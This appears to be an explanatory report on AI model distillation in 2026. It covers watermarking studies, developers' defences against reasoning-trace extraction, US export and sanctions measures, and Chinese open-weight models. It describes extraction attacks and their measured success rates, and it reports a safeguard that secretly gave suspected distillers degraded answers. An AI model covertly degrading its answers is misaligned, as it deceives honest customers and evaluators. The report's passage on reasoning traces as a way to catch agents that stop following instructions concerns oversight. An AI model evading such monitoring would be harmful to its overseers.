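Ma and colleagues plant a fact instead of a statistical preference. Their rewriter inserts an arbitrary statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the traces, and the developer later asks the suspected student about the trigger. They ran 100 trials on each of three student models, choosing the questions at random each time. With 20 questions per trial, they detected the mark in at least 99% of trials on every model. Models without the mark triggered false alarms in at most 2% of trials, and the teacher's accuracy did not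 fall. The ordinary green list mostly failed in the same comparison, but 20 answers are far too few for a test that needs tens of thousands of tokens. One drawback of the planted fact is that an honest customer who reads a marked trace will find a meaningless equation in it.

A distiller may also use the teacher only to grade the student's attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, so no text passes from teacher to student. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the mark in the grades by slightly rewarding particular forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The student adopts these habits, and the developer can test for them. The mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

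### From small students to industrial training

Nearly all the models in these experiments had 1 billion to 8 billion weights, and most of the tests used school or competition mathematics. The developers that US agencies accuse of distillation build far larger models, for programming and tool use as well as mathematics, and allegedly draw on several American models at once. Ma and colleagues explicitly assume a single teacher.

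Companies also keep training models after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that further training largely undid the harm that mild versions of antidistillation sampling had done to small student models.

Whether a watermark could still be detected after copying at industrial scale depends partly on how much of the training data is marked. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude contained an estimated 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, which would make up 8% to 19% of a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's. That is above the 5% that Sander and colleagues needed for detection with access to the model's weights. In a set ten times larger, the share would be below 2%. But the 5% threshold may not apply at this scale, because 5% of their data was only 700,000 tokens, and billions of marked tokens might leave a stronger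 trace even as a small share.

Watermarks also cannot help with answers that a developer has already sold without one. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing tests for distillation often depend on a mark planted in the teacher beforehand. Researchers have also tried methods that need no planted mark, such as testing whether a suspect model shares private knowledge of the original model's training data, an approach that *Watermark Basins* (2026) traces back to 2021. If a student learned from unmarked answers, the developer has to rely on such evidence or on its own account records.

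## What model developers deployed against distillation in 2026

Most of the defences that developers deployed in 2026 were simpler than those in academic papers. Developers hid their models' reasoning, blocked suspicious requests and closed accounts. Anthropic also tried secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, and apologized for it within days. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that outsiders could extract far less reasoning from their models than before, though each company was evaluating its own defences.

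### Hiding the reasoning

A student model learns more from a long reasoning trace than from a short answer, so developers protected the traces first. OpenAI did not show them by default. Google's Gemini API showed them at first, and Muennighoff and colleagues used it to get their 1,000 training examples. Google soon hid the traces too, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Anthropic returns a summary or an empty field but still bills customers for the hidden reasoning as output.

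Anthropic has tested how much summarizing a model's traces protects against distillation. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, while one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%. The difference of 43 problems is unlikely to be due to chance.

The share of the benefit a distiller loses by training on summaries instead of full traces depends on the student's score before training. For a student that started at 60%, full traces added 20.4 points and summaries added 11.8, more than half as much. For one that started at 70%, full traces added 10.4 points and summaries only 1.8.

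OpenAI ran a similar comparison on programming and defensive security work. According to O'Shei (2026), *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries. Hidden traces could still leak, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an organized effort to extract them that began by early July.

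### Secretly worse answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a hidden safeguard that made the model's answers worse when it flagged a request as possible distillation. Researchers and competitors objected that this could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026). Anthropic apologized and said it would instead send suspected requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and let users see the switch, as it already did with some risky requests about biology, chemistry and hacking.

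The researchers had good reason to worry, because a large evaluation can look a lot like distillation. CrowdStrike, for example, sent R1 thousands of variations on 50 tasks. A tester who sent that many to Fable 5 might have triggered the safeguard, and would then have recorded the degraded answers as the model's normal performance.

Anthropic argued for secrecy on the grounds that an invisible safeguard is easier to target narrowly. This is plausible, since a distiller who gets no signal can't easily work out which requests trigger the safeguard and rephrase them.

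In September the US government recommended something close to what Anthropic had just abandoned. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American developers to take three steps:

- **Detect distillers.** Developers should watch for unusual prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and subscriptions used far more heavily than usual. The agencies say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams.
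- **Alter the answers.** Developers should "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the distillers gain less from them.
- **Share information.** Model developers, cloud companies and resellers should compare what they see, because distillers spread their requests among many providers.

The agencies suggest telling legitimate researchers, but not suspects, about the altered answers, according to TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. TNW objects that nobody has proved anything against these users, and that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing.

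The agencies' description of distillers supports both sides. The agencies say that distillers switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one, and a visible refusal signals when to switch. But they also say that distillers check answer quality to detect countermeasures. Ordinary customers usually run no such checks, so a secret change could mislead honest customers for longer than it misleads distillers. The exception for researchers would help only those whom the developer can identify, and an independent tester may be using an ordinary account.

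### Tying a trace to its conversation

Anthropic's next measures were mostly visible to customers. The first concerned the encrypted copy of the reasoning trace, which Anthropic calls a thinking block. Claude can build on its earlier reasoning only if the customer's program sends back the block and the rest of the conversation with each new request. The API now checks that nothing before the block has changed, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes.

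Suppose a program asks Claude to repair a file and then to write a test for it. The second request contains the first request, Claude's reply, the thinking block and the new instruction. If the program has shortened the first request, the check fails and the API returns an error. A developer can have the API drop the thinking block instead, and Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created on or after 31 August, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. Older accounts could keep editing their conversations until they moved to the models released on 9 November, which apply the check to all accounts.

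| Model | Release in 2026 | Accounts that the check covers | Blocks work only in the account that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Created on or after 31 August | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Created on or after 31 August | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Created on or after 31 August | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Created on or after 31 August | Yes |
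| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | All | Yes |

The last column shows a second restriction. On the newer models, only the account that produced a block, or a linked account, can use that block. This protects private information in the reasoning if someone leaks a transcript. It also makes it harder for distillers to reuse collected transcripts on a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. On a wider range of models, the API can also ignore blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing.

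A third restriction applies between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot read blocks from the more capable Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's technical documentation. Without this rule, someone could move a strong model's reasoning to a weaker model with weaker safeguards.

### Blocking, limiting and charging

Anthropic also uses two-stage classifiers, programs that sort requests into suspicious and acceptable ones, to block attempts to extract the reasoning. In such systems, the first stage is usually a quick check that lets most requests through, and the second examines the rest more carefully. If the first stage flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the system would block only 0.08% of legitimate requests.

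By October the classifiers protected Anthropic's main commercial models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. According to 许, Anthropic says the classifiers are now nearly as robust as its safeguards against helping people develop biological weapons.

Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face stricter usage limits and may lose access. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Banning an account is faster than filing a lawsuit, and Anthropic does not have to establish who owns the account.

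Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that on 24 September the company resumed charging for some requests that its safeguards refuse before Claude produces any output. The charge applies to three categories, "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction", in which Anthropic says it measures few false positives. Before the change, a distiller could retry after such a refusal for free. A blocked request of 20,000 tokens to Fable 5.1 now costs $0.20, at $10 per million input tokens. A customer blocked once by mistake loses little, but half a million blocked requests of that size would cost a distiller $100,000.

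Resellers are a harder problem, because many people's requests can arrive through one account. On 20 October Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a reseller identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then ban one customer without cutting off the reseller. This gives an honest reseller a reason to cooperate, but a reseller that exists to hide its customers could supply false profiles or none.

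Text from Fable 5.1 and some other Claude models also carries a watermark, which Anthropic presents as a way to mark AI-generated text, not as a defence against distillation. A student model trained on this text might inherit the watermark, but that would not show that its developer had used fraudulent accounts, because honest customers' text carries the watermark too.

### The claimed fall of 90 to 99%

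On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that the new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic measured this by "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to a Reuters story, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers can still collect ordinary answers and train on those.

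The figure is Anthropic's own estimate of what people it had identified as distillers took from its platform. It can miss a campaign that has learned to avoid detection. Suppose distillers used to extract a billion tokens a month and Anthropic detected all of them. If they now extract 220 million and Anthropic detects only 20 million, the measured fall is 98% but the true fall is 78%.

The remaining 1 to 10% could still be useful. One per cent of a billion tokens is 10 million, about twice the number in Muennighoff and colleagues' thousand examples. But the distiller could no longer choose the best examples from a huge collection.

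Radar Digital reports that Anthropic acknowledges it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the new defences together. Anthropic also says it does not know how long the results will last. Some of the measures had been in place for only a few weeks, so the fall may partly reflect distillers who had not yet adapted.

### Costs to customers and to Anthropic

Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, so they could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. If distillers sent 1,000 requests alongside that million and the classifiers caught them all, up to half of the blocked requests would still come from honest customers. A single block is therefore weak evidence against an account, and it makes sense that Anthropic's stricter usage limits depend on repeated attempts.

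If 0.1% of requests were wrongly blocked at random, an agent that makes 50 requests to finish a programming task would have about a 5% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. In practice the errors probably cluster, so most customers may never see one, while someone who studies how models reason may see many.

The check on earlier messages affects more developers than the classifiers do. Long conversations are expensive, so many programs replace older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Others insert reminders or change the list of available tools partway through. Any of these changes can now cause an error. Dropping the thinking blocks avoids the error but can make Claude produce many more tokens, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap.

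Anthropic has released replacements for the most common edits, including a compaction tool that shortens a conversation without invalidating the reasoning that follows. Anthropic also says that leaving a conversation unchanged lets the API reuse stored work more often, which makes requests cheaper and faster. People who use Claude through Anthropic's apps do not have to change anything.

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes agents harder to supervise, and better software doesn't fix this. O'Shei argues that customers pay for the reasoning and need it for supervision. A reasoning trace is not always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and someone who sees that sign early can stop the agent before it does damage. Summaries preserve some of these signs, as do the short progress notes that certain Claude models can return between steps,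 but customers have to trust that a summary includes the ones that matter.

Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which 许 puts at trillions of tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, each trillion tokens would bring in $4 million as input or $20 million as output, though discounts for repeated input could greatly reduce this. That volume is several times Lambert's estimate for the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February.

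Developers have an incentive not to defend against distillation, because defences cost money to build, inconvenience honest customers, and block distillers who were paying for access. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing is the easier choice.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards on individual requests and answers, and action against coordinated campaigns. OpenAI's API also ties hidden reasoning to the messages before it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the later reasoning automatically, whereas Anthropic's returns an error unless the developer has chosen otherwise.

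OpenAI tested its defenses by trying to extract reasoning from its own models. The average success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

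If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a distiller would now need about 500 attempts per success in the first case, up from two, and 111 in the second, up from about four. Making that many attempts is expensive and easy to notice, so a low success rate makes account bans more effective.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measured | Reasoning tokens that identified distillers extracted | Success of its own test attacks |
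| Reported change | Down 90 to 99% | 54.0% to 0.2%, and 22.9% to 0.9% |
| What the measure can miss | Campaigns that the company did not detect | Attacks that the company did not try |
| Accounts banned | Tens of thousands in total | Thousands to tens of thousands a week |

The two sets of figures therefore cannot show which company is better protected. OpenAI's ban figures do suggest that distillers can replace lost accounts quickly, since the company keeps having to close thousands every week.

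Google has published less about its defences, apart from its February report on the campaign to extract Gemini's reasoning. xAI does not appear to have published a comparable account, although the three US agencies say that Chinese companies distilled its Grok models too.

Anthropic warns that distillers will move to less protected models if only some developers defend theirs, and it has urged cloud companies and other providers to adopt similar measures. OpenAI says it already shares signs of attack with others in the industry, DoNews reports. That would help a provider recognize a distiller that another has banned, though the provider must also be willing to lose the customer.

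## Government measures against distillers, April to December 2026

Companies can close accounts and hide reasoning traces, but they cannot punish a distiller abroad. By early December 2026, the US government had warned about distillation, advised companies how to resist it and restricted the computing power that Chinese developers rent overseas. It had not publicly penalized anyone for distilling an American model, and neither of the main bills on distillation appears to have become law.

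### The April memo

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office sent federal agency heads a memo, NSTM-4. In it, he accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models. The memo also contains four promises, which Uren lists.

| Promise | What had followed by early December |
|---|---|
| Share information about attacks with American companies | A presidential order in June to form partnerships with companies; the three agencies' advisory in September |
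| Help companies coordinate their defences | No new legal protection for companies that share data |
| Help develop best practices against distillation | The detection and response advice in the September advisory |
| "Explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable | No published sanctions or export blacklisting for distillation |

The White House's June order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships could involve sharing intelligence, staging mock attacks and helping to vet staff.

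Uren thought the April promises were reasonable but weak and compared them to the measures that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments and sent Beijing a formal complaint. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

The memo did not mention export controls on chips, which Uren considers the government's most effective tool. President Trump was due in Beijing the following month, hoping for economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, listed three gaps in the memo: it did not connect distillation to chip exports, address the American chips that Chinese companies rent outside China, or identify the legal powers the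 government would use against distillers.

### The Entity List and DeepSeek

The measure discussed most in Washington was the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to add.

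The list restricts what a company can receive from the United States but does not stop it from selling or giving away its products there. If Commerce listed DeepSeek, an American chipmaker would need a licence to send it even an ordinary processor, but an American office could still download R1.

Listing would not add much to the chip controls either. Exporters already need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A listing would extend the requirement to less advanced chips, other equipment and software.

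Putting a company on the list can have limited effect. Commerce added Zhipu (Z.ai) in January 2025, but the company later released GLM-5.2 and, according to US agencies, distilled American models.

Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (16 June 2026) reports that the committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but Commerce never published the decision. More than 100 other companies were in the same position. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions. TVB News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that China controls much of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, which American manufacturers need, and that it objects to the list as an abuse of export controls.

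Reuters describes American complaints against DeepSeek that go well beyond distillation. A State Department official said in 2025 that the company supported China's military and intelligence services and tried to obtain advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Anthropic published its distillation findings later, in February 2026.

From 2018 to 2024, BIS added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). It added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, when the earlier pace would have produced about seven rounds of additions. The pause weakened the list because smugglers keep setting up new intermediaries.

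In November, BIS added seven more companies to the Entity List: a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore business suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of chip diversion but did not state in the rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. DeepSeek was not among the seven, and its listing still appears to be unpublished.

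### Whether an answer from a model is an export

The Entity List is less useful against distillation because, under the usual reading of the rules, selling a company access to Claude or GPT doesn't count as an export. An export is a transfer of goods, software or technology, and an API customer receives none of the model's software or weights. Commerce similarly concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing that renting out computing capacity is a service rather than an export.

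An answer could still contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted component, but a solved mathematics problem does not. The Biden administration's January 2025 AI export rule came closer to covering models. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. But a distiller never receives the weights, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

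When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to the model for everyone. This suggests that the department thinks export law can apply to hosted models.

Treating every answer as an export was meant to protect companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, but they, not the distiller, would be the exporters. If a listed company bought answers through a false account, the American developer would have made an unlicensed export, and the government can impose civil penalties for that without proving intent.

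### Bills that would list or sanction distillers

Two bills would create penalties specifically for distillation. Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. In June, Huizenga filed its text with the House Rules Committee (2026) as an amendment to a larger bill. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the second, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, in August.

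Both bills would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and foreign resellers that knowingly supply accounts for those attacks. The bills differ on what happens after that.

| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Entity List | The committee must vote on whether to add them | Commerce must add them |
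| Attacks that can lead to listing | Those after the first assessment | Earlier and later ones |
| Freezing property and banning transactions | The President may | The President must |
| Way out | A vote against, or no sanctions | A presidential waiver, with a report to Congress |

The House bill requires the committee to vote, but Commerce could easily leave the result unpublished, as it did after the committee voted in favour in DeepSeek's case. The Senate bill removes that choice. A president who wanted to spare a company would have to certify to Congress that doing so was in the national interest, and explain why.

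The House bill might leave the committee only a month of conduct to vote on. The committee would have to vote within 210 days of the bill becoming law, but only on attacks made after the first assessment, which could take 180 of those days. The campaign that the agencies say DeepSeek ended in mid-2025 would not count towards listing, although the President could still impose sanctions for it.

Sanctions would restrict more than the Entity List does because they would bar American companies from both selling to a sanctioned developer and paying for its API. It is less clear whether they would also apply to someone who downloads free weights.

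Under either bill, the government would avoid many of the difficulties of a private lawsuit. It would not need to show that anyone owned a copyright in the answers, that a secret was taken or that the developer lost money. It could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume or timing, the use of coordinated accounts or a focus on particular skills. In the earlier example of a Shenzhen lab that buys answers through a Singapore reseller, the government could act against both the lab and the reseller, even though the lab never accepted the developer's terms.

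But the definition also covers much milder conduct. An "attack" includes training a model on a closed model's answers when the terms forbid it, even if the customer uses a real name and pays in full. Both bills cover any foreign person who carries out an attack, not only Chinese companies, so they could apply to a Canadian start-up that trained a small model on Claude's answers without permission, but not to an American one. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), which broadly supports the House bill, considers this definition too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. Anthropic or OpenAI could in effect widen a sanctions law by rewriting its own terms.

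Supporters see the House bill as an extension of the chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed it, argues that distillation lets China get around those controls by copying American models instead of training its own. However, training the copy still requires chips.

IAPS suggested another route, a 2022 law that allows sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. No court has held that a model's answers contain its developer's trade secrets, so IAPS wants Congress to declare that distillers on the government's list have engaged in such theft.

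### Sharing threat data between rivals

The September advisory urged developers to share what they know about distillers. According to Fudan University, American developers have begun to coordinate against unauthorized distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Antitrust law complicates this coordination because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade.

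The antitrust risk for AI companies depends on what they share and what they agree to do. Sharing the network addresses behind a set of fake accounts is fairly safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Exchanging prices or sales figures would be much riskier, as would agreeing together not to serve a particular customer. A distiller is often a paying customer that wants to build a rival product, so a joint refusal could look like an attempt to keep out a competitor.

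Both bills would have Commerce set up a confidential channel for developers to report attacks. Each company could then read the warnings and decide for itself whom to block, which carries less antitrust risk than a joint decision. But neither bill gives companies immunity from antitrust claims. IAPS notes that the House bill also does not address privacy law, which may limit what a company can reveal about its users. The bill does not expressly let Commerce pass reports to other agencies, such as those that would prepare sanctions. IAPS proposed that the government first study which laws hinder the sharing of reports, so that any exemption could be narrow enough to preserve competition.

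### The November rule on overseas computing

The year's strongest measure, a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts Chinese developers' rental of American chips in other countries' data centres. Renting had let them use the chips without importing them. The rule applies to a Chinese company whether or not it has ever distilled a model.

The rule applies the licence requirement to the chips, not to remote access. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*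 (2026) reports.

Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned users. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models on American chips. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia days earlier, after reports about relationships that included one with a Megaspeed executive.

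A rough calculation shows which part of a distiller's work the rule affects. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but typically achieves around 40% of that in training, so 750 of them perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second.

| Training task | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model with 32 billion weights on DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens, once through | 8 × 10²⁰ | 46 minutes |
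| The same with 85 billion tokens, the highest estimate for Moonshot's exchanges with Claude | 1.6 × 10²² | 15 hours |
| Train R1's base model (37 billion weights in use, 14.8 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |

A developer could therefore fine-tune a model on distilled answers without renting enough chips to reach the threshold. The rule is a much greater obstacle to training a new base model or to the long reinforcement learning that usually follows distillation.

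### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese developers were falling behind. According to The Business Times' version of the story, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. The information came from unnamed people familiar with the companies.

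| Reported effect | Had it happened by 26 November? | Cause given by the sources |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses November | Nearly: the month was almost over | Partly distillation defences |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | No | The computing rule |
| Moonshot's work slows | Yes | Distillation defences |
| Moonshot's releases come a year or more apart | No | Complete loss of overseas computing |

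The rule was too new to explain much of GLM-5.5's missed date, unless data centres had turned Z.ai away in anticipation of it. Its effects are mostly forecast rather than observed, and Moonshot's forecast assumes restrictions more drastic than the rule, which requires licences above a threshold but is not a complete ban. Moonshot had not missed a release date. It unveiled Kimi K3 in July, so K4 would arrive in January 2027 after a six-month gap, or in mid-2027 after a year's gap.

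The evidence that distillation defences had already begun to delay models is thin. One person said the defences were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay, but did not say how large a part. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many weights as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that week, and a model that large could be late for many reasons. Chip problems can also cause delays without any new rule. According to Uren, DeepSeek's V4 came out late after the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips.

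The computing rule probably threatens Moonshot more than Z.ai. Moonshot trains its models on rented computers abroad, while Z.ai has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). KIberblick, citing The Information, says Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing K3. Moonshot was looking for more capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. If Moonshot slows in 2027 while Z.ai recovers, that would suggest that the computing rule was the cause, since both companies face the same distillation defences.

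David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has suggested that companies' own defences make immediate government intervention less necessary (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The slowdown at Moonshot that Reuters reported supports his view, because it began before the government had penalized anyone. But Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, so defences at two companies were not enough. The government could press other American developers to adopt similar defences, or act against the resellers that supply the accounts, without putting DeepSeek on any list.

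## Why downloadable weights are hard to ban

The November rule on overseas computing may delay future Chinese models, but it does not affect those already available to download. The Trump administration floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*, and Senator Hawley's 2025 bill could have had much the same effect. By early December 2026, no general ban was in force, and most private companies could use the models as they liked.

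Supporters of restrictions say foreign open-weight models bring hidden risks into American products, and that companies will come to depend on these models. Opponents say a ban would raise costs and would hardly affect anyone willing to ignore it. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from one congressional investigation.

### What the House committees found

The House committees on homeland security and on China investigated American companies' use of Chinese models from April to November 2026. They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The House Homeland Security Committee says investigators also read the companies' internal evaluations of the models,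 received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

| Company | Chinese models it used | What the committees learned |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the United States | An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot base model, inside its own flagship model, Composer 2 | The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model |
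| DoorDash | 25 model families in "non-trivial" use | Replacing one model could take up to six months; most other uses could move almost immediately |

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Three selected companies cannot show how common the practice is, but they show why it is hard to measure. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid or contracted with any Chinese developer, so neither company's accounts would reveal that it used the models. DoorDash counted a use as non-trivial if it cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. The total for all 25 families could therefore be as low as $125,000, which is easy to overlook in a large company's budget.

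Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. This figure shows that Chinese models are popular with developers, but it is a poor measure of how much the models are used. A company may download the same file every time its servers restart, or download it once and use it to serve a million customers. The figure also includes downloads by users outside the United States.

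The investigators also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek's model, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. These findings show that the Chinese military finds the models useful. Large American companies use some of the same model families, but the findings don't show that Airbnb's use of Qwen helps the Chinese military. The military could use Qwen even if every American company stopped using it.

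### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, think the United States is repeating an old mistake. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI also became common among police forces, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

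The chairmen argue that AI models are even harder to deal with than radios and drones, because people can copy, alter and rename a model without disclosing where it came from. They are right that this makes models harder to trace, but DoorDash's answers suggest that models are easier to replace than radios. A phone company has to buy new radios and send crews to install them on towers, whereas DoorDash could change the model behind most of its systems almost at once. The hardest case would take six months, which is a significant delay but much shorter than the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment.

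The chairmen made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal use. These restrictions would not affect Airbnb's customer service unless Airbnb used the same system for a federal contract.

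### Finding the copies

A general ban would have to deal with copies that people already have. A 100-megabit home connection can download a 200-gigabyte model in about four and a half hours. If Congress announced a ban that took effect in 60 days, anyone who wanted the model would have time to download it.

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone shared the weights through BitTorrent, which lets users fetch pieces of a file from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but could not recover the file from people who had it. Chinese developers want their models to spread, so they would not help enforce a ban. Alibaba's own repository, ModelScope, would remain available from China even if Hugging Face removed every Chinese model.

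A website can recognize an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing even one weight changes the hash. Compressing a 200-gigabyte model from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink the file to about 50 gigabytes and change its hash, although the model would behave much as before. Further training also changes the hash.

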